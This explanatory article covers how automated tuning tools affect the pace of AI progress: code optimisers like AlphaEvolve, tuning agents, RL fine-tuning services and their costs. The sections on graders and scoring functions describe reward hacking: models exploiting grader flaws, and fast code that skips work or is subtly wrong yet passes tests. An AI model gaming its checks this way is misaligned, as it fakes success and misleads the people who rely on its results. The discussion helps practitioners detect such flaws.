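# How automated tuning of AI models affects the pace of AI progress

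## What are automated tuning tools, and how could they speed up AI progress?

Automated tuning tools are AI systems and cloud services that do part of the work of training and improving AI models. They include programs that rewrite training code, agents that plan and run whole experiments, and rented hardware with training software already installed. Laboratories use them mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Language models also power many of the tools, so a better model can improve the tools used to build the next one. This feedback loop is a large part of why forecasters of AI progress follow these tools.

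If a tool makes one step of a researcher's work ten times faster, the researcher gets more done, but not ten times more, because that step is only part of the job. Whether models then improve faster depends on other limits, such as the supply of chips.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch to make the correct token more likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

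Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Anyone can download someone else's open-weight model and train it further.

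RL uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining. The model has to produce many attempts before it has anything to learn from, so much of the computing goes into generating text, and chips run further below their peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed lower hardware utilisation for RL for this reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Lower utilisation leaves more room for engineers or automated tools to make RL faster.

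The division into stages is a simplification. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list everything that AI researchers do. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code recur in every stage.

### Where the time and the compute go

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into a cycle of four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. Epoch AI's list is more detailed, with six categories and more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The "Run" category alone includes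 monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters working and keeping deployed models stable.

The most direct evidence on how researchers spend their time is a little old. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers. Their accounts suggested that forming hypotheses takes relatively little of a project's time, while coding and debugging take a great deal, even for senior people. Coding agents have since changed this. AI was generating half of the new code at Google by early 2026, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, who expect human effort to shift towards checking that experiments were set up and run correctly.

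Compute is the computing work that training and experiments consume. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took only 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, with wide error bars. The shares of actual computation may differ, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

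A tuning tool that halved the compute needed for final runs and did nothing else would have freed less than 5% of OpenAI's research compute that year. The same improvement applied to the experiments would have affected a much larger share of that compute.

### Code optimisers, tuning agents and tuning services

A code optimiser searches for faster or better programs. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. A language model proposes changes, and the system runs each variant, keeps the good ones and prompts the model for more. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. The program may be an entire training script or a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs repeatedly during training. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, involves similar work on a small scale. In April 2026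 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a note sorting the contest's improvements into human and agent contributions.

A tuning agent has a broader task than a code optimiser. Its user gives it a goal, such as a higher score on a set of medical questions, and the agent picks or generates training data, writes the script, launches the run, reads the results and decides what to try next. The benchmark PostTrainBench tests agents on this kind of work. A tuning agent changes what the model can do, whereas a code optimiser typically makes the same training cheaper. The distinction is less clear when the optimiser is scored on the quality of the trained model.

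Tuning services are cloud products that fine-tune models on the provider's hardware. They don't need to involve an AI researcher, human or artificial. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that post-training meant hiring an infrastructure team, finding GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), setting up software and debugging failed runs before the company's own service, Tinker, appeared in 2025. The company has a commercial interest in this account, but the list of tasks is fair. Customers still decide what to train the model on and how to score it.

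These tools can be used together. A tuning agent can write a grader, send training examples to a service over the internet, check the scores that come back, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and start again, all without operating a GPU itself. Thinking Machines Lab already writes documentation for coding agents alongside its guides for people. The service's engineers could also use a code optimiser on the kernels it runs on. A person still has to choose the goal, judge the result and pay.

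Automated tuning predates today's language models. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small "controller" network to design image classifiers layer by layer. Their system built and trained each design, then used its accuracy as the controller's reward. It trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. After 12,800 designs, the best one misclassified 3.65% of test images, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar type. According to a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the search took three to four weeks on those GPUs, brought the subject into the mainstream, and led to many methods that needed less computation. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017), in *Google Vizier*, describe a tuning service that Google used across the company and whose technology it offered to cloud customers. A user lists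 the adjustable settings and their permitted ranges. Vizier proposes a combination, the user's machines try it and report a score, and Vizier uses that score in choosing the next proposal. When tuning deep networks, it reached comparable results with about half the CPU-hours by stopping unpromising trials early.

In all of these systems, people listed the options in advance. Zoph and Le's controller could only pick a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, and Vizier worked from scores without any information about what the settings meant. An agent built on a language model can read the code, the error log and the relevant papers, and then make a change that nobody listed, such as a new mix of data, a different training objective or a bug fix. This freedom makes the agent less reliable. One of the researchers Owen interviewed raised the case of an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports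 failure, which leaves it unclear whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. There is much less room for that doubt when a tuner chooses from a fixed set of options.

### Four routes to faster progress

Automated tuning tools could speed up AI progress most directly by making training code run faster, so that the same chips can complete more experiments or train a larger model. However, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with researchers, reports that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, so it is uncertain how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones.

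Tools can also reduce the skilled labour that each experiment needs. A researcher who hands the coding and debugging to an agent can pursue more ideas, but each training run still takes just as long. Forethought lists that running time among the likely bottlenecks, along with compute for large experiments and collecting real-world data. It also lists removing subtle bugs among the possible gains, and this gain seems underrated. A run ruined by a bug uses as much compute as a good one, so careful automated labour can save compute as well as time.

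Tuning services also make it easier for more people to start experimenting, and someone outside the big laboratories may find a method that those laboratories missed. It is hard to tell how much these services bring in new talent and how much they make work more convenient for existing researchers. Thinking Machines Lab says the first users of its Tinker service were researchers who already had post-training experience and didn't want to manage the hardware. A discovery made on a rented open-weight model improves the strongest models only if their developers learn of it and it still works on those models.

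The remaining route is feedback, in which better models improve the tools and the tools help produce better models. Chan and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which AI systems generate software improvements that lead to more capable systems, which generate further improvements. They say that the empirical evidence for it is limited and that compute shortages and difficulty fitting AI into real workplaces could slow it, but they still find at least some speed-up plausible. Progress accelerates if each improvement to the model makes the next one easier by more than the growing difficulty of the research makes it harder. Otherwise, the loop gives a temporary boost that fades.

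### Measuring the pace

To judge whether any of this is happening, one needs a measure of how fast models improve. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, serve badly because models soon score close to 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

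score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmark.

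The pace of capability growth is then the slope of this index over time for the best models available. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The units are arbitrary (the public version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only changes in the slope are informative. If the slope doubles, models are improving twice as fast by this measure.

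A steeper slope does not show what caused it. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would add around 0.3 units a year, and growth in compute presumably supplies most of the rest. On those figures, tools that doubled the rate of algorithmic progress without changing compute growth would raise the slope from 0.55 to about 0.85, which is roughly 1.5 times as steep rather than twice. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. New kinds of model can also steepen the slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI, and linked it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Noise can also look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method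 on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

Other gaps come from the choice of benchmarks in the index. Benchmarks are often unrealistic, and the available ones lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The three measures in Epoch AI's study that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL works well because a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR had the same problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and warned that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores.

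Two of the index's omissions matter especially for tuning tools. The index doesn't measure speed or price, so a code optimiser that halved the cost of running a model would not change the model's score. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. For example, a company may gain a great deal from fine-tuning a model to read its own contracts without adding anything to the slope.

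### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic that connects a faster step to a faster whole comes from computer engineering, where Gene Amdahl used it in the 1960s to argue about the limits of parallel processors. Let the whole research cycle take one unit of time. A tool affects a share p of it and makes that share s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, the affected part now takes p/s, and the overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

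S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a cycle takes 50 working days and tuning accounts for 10 of them, so p is 0.2. If an agent makes the tuning ten times faster, those 10 days become 1, the cycle falls to 41 days, and the speed-up is 50/41, or about 1.22. If tuning took no time, the cycle would still last 40 days, for a speed-up of 1.25. The first tenfold improvement therefore achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and a second would save only another 0.9 days per cycle.

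| Share of the cycle affected | Step 2 times faster | Step 10 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The share of time a tool automates therefore matters more than the headline speed-up on the automated tasks, and people disagree widely about that share. Owen asked researchers about an agent that could swap one component of a model for a variant, fine-tune the result and evaluate it. One thought this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", which is perhaps 5%. Even a perfect agent would give the first researcher a speed-up of 2.5 and the second about 1.05. The 60% and 5% are shares of a person's working hours, but the formula uses the share of elapsed time. If a training run occupies the chips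 for two weeks regardless, faster coding shortens the cycle by a smaller percentage than it cuts working hours.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work after one part of it becomes much faster, but they may not. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If coding had previously taken half of their time, and each piece of research still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code and research. An eightfold rise suggests either that coding took up much more than half of the job, or that people now write more code for each idea, some of it perhaps wordier or less valuable. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to the case, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. All of them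 implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. That figure measures researcher uplift, the gain in what one person gets done. The research speed-up of the whole laboratory could be much smaller, since researchers who design experiments twice as fast still share the same chips.

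## How does a rented reinforcement-learning tuning service work?

In a rented tuning service, the customer runs the part of the training program that decides what the model should learn, usually a short Python script, and the provider runs the part that needs GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is a useful example because its customers can see all the steps of the training and change most of them.

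Tinker opened in October 2025 as a free private beta. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reports that early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked on problems from theorem proving to chemistry. Thinking Machines Lab ended the waitlist with its *Tinker* announcement of 12 December 2025. The company first offered 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since retired nearly all of them. Customers now choose among newer open-weight models with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, many of which also accept images.

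### What runs where

The customer's script controls the training through four main calls, which are requests it sends over the internet:

- `sample` generates text from the current version of the model and returns it with the probability the model gave to each token.
- `forward_backward` takes a batch of text and a loss function (the formula that training tries to reduce) and computes gradients, which show how a small change in each trainable weight would alter the loss.
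- `optim_step` uses those gradients to adjust the weights.
- `save_state` stores the weights and the optimiser's running records, so that training can resume later.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the customer's script can run on a computer with no GPU. The customer keeps the data, the grader and the loop that determines which call comes next, while Thinking Machines Lab spreads the computation over many GPUs and handles hardware failures. To train a different model, the customer changes one string in the code. After training, they can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

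The provider receives both the prompts and the model's attempts because it has to process them. It doesn't need the grader, only the numerical score the grader gives each attempt.

### One training step

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, is a common form of RL for language models. The model tries the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others. *Tinker RL Fine-Tuning on GSM8K Math*, a tutorial from the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, uses GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

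The script takes 100 problems and calls `sample` for four attempts at each, with a limit of 256 tokens per attempt. A grader in the customer's notebook then pulls the final number out of each attempt and compares it with the known answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. For each problem, the script subtracts the average score of the group:

advantage of attempt i = (score of attempt i) − (average score of its group)

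Suppose the first attempt at a problem is right and the other three are wrong. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the average is 0.25, so the right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The script attaches these numbers to every token of the attempts and passes the batch to `forward_backward`, which works with this objective:

objective = Σ_t (p_learner / p_sampler) × advantage

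The sum runs over all the tokens. p_sampler is the probability the model gave a token when generating it, and p_learner is the probability that the copy being trained gives the same token now. Their ratio starts close to 1 and corrects for small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Raising the objective makes the tokens of the right attempt more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. `optim_step` then adjusts the weights, and the script loads the new version for sampling and starts on the next 100 problems.

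GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so if the model made two errors that cancelled out, it reinforces both. Snowflake's script omits a step from DeepSeek's original version, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That step would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58.

When all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Snowflake's script skips such groups, although the customer has already paid to generate them. If the model solves a problem with probability q, the chance of a wasted group is q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴, which is 12.5% for a problem the model gets right half the time and 66% for one it gets right nine times in ten. Sixteen attempts per problem would cut the 66% to 19%, at four times the sampling cost. A customer can save money by picking problems of medium difficulty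 for the model, though this takes some testing beforehand.

### What a run costs

The tutorial runs ten of these steps, so the model makes 4,000 attempts at 1,000 problems. Tinker charges separately for prefill (reading a prompt), sampling (writing tokens), and training (computing gradients), according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*. The estimate below uses the November 2026 prices for Qwen3.5-4B. It assumes 150-token prompts, attempts that all reach the 256-token limit, and no skipped groups, so it is close to an upper bound.

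| Meter | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 600,000 | $0.33 | $0.20 |
| Sampling | 1,024,000 | $1.005 | $1.03 |
| Training | 1,624,000 | $0.737 | $1.20 |
| Total | | | about $2.40 |

The tutorial allows 20 minutes for the training. It is a demonstration rather than an experiment, because it tests the trained model on only 50 problems. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

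Large runs cost far more than Snowflake's tutorial. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt ran to 8,000 tokens, that many on Tinker with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model of roughly similar size, would cost about $1.1 million, excluding prompts. Much of the difference comes from the length of the attempts, since a model that reasons at length may write thirty times as many tokens per attempt as the tutorial allows.

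Prices have moved in both directions. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), from the GPU-rental company Beam, records that Thinking Machines Lab raised prices on 17 July 2026 by about 50% for prefill and sampling and about 10% for training, citing the cost of compute. The increase affected RL customers most, because they sample constantly. By October, Thinking Machines Lab was advertising price cuts from efficiency gains, but the cuts seem selective. Of the ten models in Huynh's table, eight cost the same to sample and train in November as they did after the July increase. Sampling from Qwen3.5-9B had become 60% cheaper, and a temporary discount had halved the price of one Nvidia model. Newer models offer better value. Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights and costs slightly less to sample than the 4-billion-weight Qwen model in the tutorial.

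This is possible because Inkling 2 Small is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights (17 billion) for each token, and Thinking Machines Lab prices such models by the number of weights in use.

### LoRA and the shared model

Tinker doesn't adjust the model's original weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA substitutes

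W′ = W + γBA

where W stays fixed, γ is a constant, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank. The adapter therefore has r × (d_in + d_out) trainable weights for that matrix, against d_in × d_out in the original.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, the setting in Snowflake's tutorial, LoRA adjusts 262,144, or 1.6% as many. A rank-32 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million weights, compared with the model's 8 billion. The adapter takes up roughly 175 megabytes and the model 16 gigabytes. The matrix B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until the first update.

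Because every customer's run leaves W unchanged, the provider can keep one copy of the model in GPU memory and attach a different adapter for each customer. LoRA also needs less memory for training. Full fine-tuning stores gradients and optimiser records for every weight, often at higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as generating text from the same model, while training with LoRA takes only slightly more chips than generating text.

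Customers share the machines' time as well as their memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that work in repeated "clock cycles". In each cycle, a pool computes gradients and updates for several adapters, often from different customers. When one customer trains on small batches or has a slow grader, other customers' work keeps the expensive chips busy. This sharing can make individual steps slow, because a small batch takes as long as a large one and waiting times vary with the load.

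A script loses more time if it waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it sends `optim_step`, because it misses the next cycle and each training step takes three cycles instead of one. The script in Snowflake's tutorial does this. The delay hardly matters over ten steps, but over thousands it could make a run much longer. The price would stay the same, since Tinker charges by the token.

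#### Does LoRA learn as well?

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, trying a range of learning rates for each method so that a poor setting would not skew the comparison. In RL on maths problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. They had expected this because RL supplies very little information. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Their run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could therefore teach the model at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights. By the same reasoning, the scores from the 4,000 attempts in Snowflake's tutorial carry at most 4,000 bits.

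LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in supervised training when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some settings large batches hurt its performance more. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher and had to be applied to all the layers of the network. Earlier users may have underrated LoRA because they applied it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended.

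Thinking Machines Lab sells a tuning service that offers only LoRA, so it had a commercial interest in this result. But it published the settings, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the experiments with open software and puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's. The narrow scope of the RL tests is a better reason for caution. They used models of about 8 billion weights on maths problems with checkable answers, so they don't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning on the largest models, or in long tasks where the model uses tools and a grader can return more than one bit of information.

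### Services that ask only for data and a grader

Other companies' services leave the customer less to do and decide. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer writes a grader, uploads prompts, starts the job, watches the scores and deploys the result. OpenAI runs the training loop, including the grader, and keeps the weights. Several dozen to a few hundred examples are enough for a first try.

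OpenAI is now closing this service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. RL customers have probably lost that ability already, because the only model they could train was o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025 that OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

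Microsoft still sells much the same product. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide covers o4-mini, which any customer can tune, and GPT-5, which is available by invitation. A job pauses when it has cost $5,000, and the customer can then take the latest version of the model or continue with no further spending limit. An invitation gives an outside company a rare chance to apply RL to one of OpenAI's larger closed models, though GPT-5 is now more than a year old and several generations behind.

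Amazon has added open-weight models to its Bedrock tuning service. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, along with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Customers can score a model's attempts with fixed rules, another model as judge, or their own code, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). SageMaker AI, another Amazon product, supports more models. In March 2026 it added models with up to about 120 billion weights, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

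At launch, AWS claimed that reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock raised accuracy by 66% on average over the untuned model. The figure is hard to use because a rise from 30% to 50% would count as about 66%, and because the comparison leaves out cheaper methods such as supervised fine-tuning or a better prompt.

### Low-level training interfaces

Tinker's design has imitators. Snowflake's Cortex Training, which is in public preview, has almost the same calls under slightly different names: `generate`, `forward_backward`, `step` and `weight_sync`, which copies newly trained weights to the machines that generate text. As with Tinker, the customer's loop runs on a machine without a GPU. Snowflake says that Cortex Training, unlike Tinker, offers full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, so it can handle jobs too large for an adapter, such as continued pretraining. The exercise in Snowflake's *Own Your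 Intelligence* trains an 8-billion-weight model on 200 stock-ordering decisions from an invented company. It requires eight of Nvidia's H200 chips and 20 to 30 minutes of GPU time.

Together AI announced another such service in *Together Post-Training* in November 2026. The same month, Anthony (2026) reported on OpenRL in *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes*. A group at Google uses OpenRL to run the RL loop on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing clusters of machines. Baseten copies Tinker most closely and uses the same function names. Huynh warned in July that people could take their trained weights away from Tinker but would have to rewrite their training code. A rival that accepts nearly the same code removes much of that work, which makes customers less dependent on one supplier.

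The two designs suit different users. A company that wants a model to sort insurance claims can upload its data to Bedrock without having to think about gradients. A researcher with an idea for a new loss function can't test it there, but can write it into a Tinker script in an afternoon. Low-level interfaces like Tinker's seem more important for the pace of AI progress because researchers can use them to develop new training methods. They also suit a tuning agent, which can write the training loop itself.

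### What the services save

A service can save a team labour, waiting time or money, and the evidence differs for each.

Saved labour is the most plausible benefit and the worst measured. Researchers at OpenHands, which makes coding agents, told Snowflake that they used to spend "days to weeks on cluster management and debugging" and now spend all of their time on experiments. Computer Weekly's *AWS simplifies model customisation* reported Amazon's claim that SageMaker AI cuts customisation from months to days. Vendors chose both examples, and neither comes with a record of hours before and after. The saving also depends on the customer. Thinking Machines Lab describes Tinker as the kind of interface that frontier laboratories already use internally. If that's right, a university group may save weeks by using it, while OpenAI or Google would save almost nothing.

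Snowflake reports that Arctic RL, its open-source training software, cut the time to train a model that writes database queries from about 5 days to about 36 hours on 32 H200 chips. The company calls this a 3.5-fold speed-up. Total chip time fell from about 3,800 GPU-hours to 1,150. These figures again come from the vendor.

Most of the gain seems to come from processing each prompt only once. In GRPO, all the attempts at a problem share one prompt, but ordinary training software processes that prompt again for every attempt. Suppose a prompt describing a database has 4,000 tokens and the model makes 16 attempts of 500 tokens each. The usual method processes 16 × 4,500 = 72,000 tokens, while Arctic RL processes 4,000 + 16 × 500 = 12,000. This is a sixfold reduction, which matches Snowflake's stated maximum for the training step. With the short prompts and four attempts of the GSM8K tutorial,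 the same method would save only 28% of the tokens. Arctic RL also generates new attempts while it trains on earlier ones, so fewer chips sit idle.

The large speed-up therefore applies to one kind of task and was measured against one configuration of rival software. On a text-to-query task that Snowflake built from public data, Arctic RL was 1.4 times as fast as one open-source alternative and 1.5 times as fast as another. These smaller speed-ups are a better guide to what to expect on other tasks, and they are still useful, because a laboratory that runs the same RL experiment in two-thirds of the time can run 50% more experiments on the same chips.

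Renting by the token often costs more than renting the hardware. Huynh calculates that a customer could fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on a rented A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $0.09 per million tokens, when Tinker charged $0.40. Beam rents out such chips, so it gains from the comparison, but the arithmetic is easy to check: the chip costs $1.30 an hour and processes 14 million tokens in that time. But a rented chip costs the same when it is idle. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40% to 50% utilisation, which seems too high for small models. On Huynh's own figures, and at Tinker's current price of $0.44, the rented chip is cheaper if it is busy more than about 21% of the time.

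The sums are small, however. Training on 50 million tokens costs about $22 on Tinker and under $5 on the rented chip, so half an hour of an engineer's time spent fixing the cluster would cancel the savings. Token pricing makes the most sense for short, interrupted experiments and for very large models that need many machines at once. Snowflake advertises costs up to 61% below those of competing services, based on its own benchmark.

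### What stays with the customer

Any mistake in the customer's choice of task, problems or grader passes straight into the model.

OpenAI's guide lists some conditions for a suitable task. Qualified experts working separately should agree on the answers. The model must already succeed some of the time, since a model that always fails gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The task should also be hard to pass by guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question will, on average, score 1 once and 0 three times in every four attempts. GRPO then gives the lucky guess an advantage of +0.75, the same as it would give a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

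A grader can also reward the wrong thing. Snowflake's GSM8K grader looks for an answer in a marked box, and if it finds none, it takes the last number in the text. An attempt cut off at the 256-token limit can therefore score 1 because an intermediate figure happens to match the answer. This is a minor problem on grade-school maths, but in a long run on a harder task, the model will learn to exploit such a flaw more often because doing so scores well, which researchers call reward hacking.

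The grader for Snowflake's database model runs the model's query and checks whether it returns the same rows as the correct query. If the test database is small, two queries with different meanings can return identical rows. For example, a query for customers who spent more than $100 and one for customers who spent at least $100 return different results only if somebody spent exactly $100. Snowflake's engineers added unusual rows to the test data to separate such queries, and made the comparison stricter. This required knowledge of databases and of the mistakes the model was likely to make, which renting GPUs does not provide.

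Microsoft advises customers to compare the average reward on training problems with the average on a separate validation set, and to suspect reward hacking if the two diverge. This catches a model that has memorised quirks of the training problems, but not one that has learned a trick that fools the grader on every problem, because both averages would rise together. Somebody has to read the model's attempts, or score a sample of them in a different way, to find such a trick.

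## How much do AI-designed improvements to training code save?

The published savings are around 1% for code that specialists had already optimised heavily, and much larger for some other code. A code optimiser needs a grader, as reinforcement learning does, but the grader scores programs instead of answers. For training code, the score is usually the program's speed.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail how Google DeepMind's code optimiser works:

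1. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version and returns one or more numbers. The starting program can be crude.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage of the old code and its replacement.
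4. The system applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score. Promising programs become parents in later rounds, and the loop repeats.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals per search. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions and could change only 10 to 20 lines of code. Because AlphaEvolve tests fewer candidates, it can spend around 100 compute-hours scoring each one. It can also try candidates on small, easy tests first and drop candidates that do badly.

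Language models often propose code that is slow or wrong, but the loop still works as long as bad programs get bad scores. A gap in the scoring function can lead to the same reward hacking as a flawed grader. If an engineer scores a matrix-multiplication routine on speed alone, a version that skips part of the multiplication would win. The scorer must also check the output on the kinds of input the routine will receive in use. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* warns of fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. Noise causes a similar problem, because the best of several thousand noisy scores is partly due to luck.

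Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an automatic score, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Training code suits the method well when the aim is to do the same computation faster. Changes that alter what the model learns are harder to score, since their effect on a large model may only show up after an expensive run.

### Google's results in 2025

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

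Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of that kernel's share of training time. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total (1/18.7). This assumes that the whole 1% came from this kernel, and that the kernel did not run alongside other work that would have taken just as long anyway. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. On the central estimate, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

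AlphaEvolve also achieved a speedup of up to 32.5% in an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Google DeepMind gave no corresponding figure for training time. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The 0.7% may well save more computing than the 1%, because it applies to everything Google runs, though much of that is unrelated to AI development.

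The labour saving is probably the most important of the 2025 results. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It did not publish the hours involved, and someone still has to write the scoring function. The saving still matters because a large model uses many kernels, and new chips and model designs need new ones. An engineer who would never spend a month on a kernel to save 0.2% of training time might well spend an afternoon setting up a search.

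### The 2026 results and the public release

By May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, work that had previously taken people months. The paper gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% figure from 2025 is still the best guide to the effect on a leading model.

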